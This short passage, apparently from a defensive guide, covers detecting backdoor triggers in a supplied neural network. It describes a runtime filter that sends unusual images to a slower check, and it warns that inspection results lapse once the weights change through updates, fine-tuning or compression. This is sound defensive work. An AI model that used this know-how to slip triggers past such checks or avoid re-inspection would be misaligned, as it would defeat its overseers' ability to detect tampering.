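Once the network is in use, a fast filter can set aside unusual images for a slower check. This may catch a trigger that every earlier test missed. The earlier results apply only to the file the inspector examined. If the supplier sends an update, or the user fine-tunes or compresses the network, the weights change and the inspector has to test them again.
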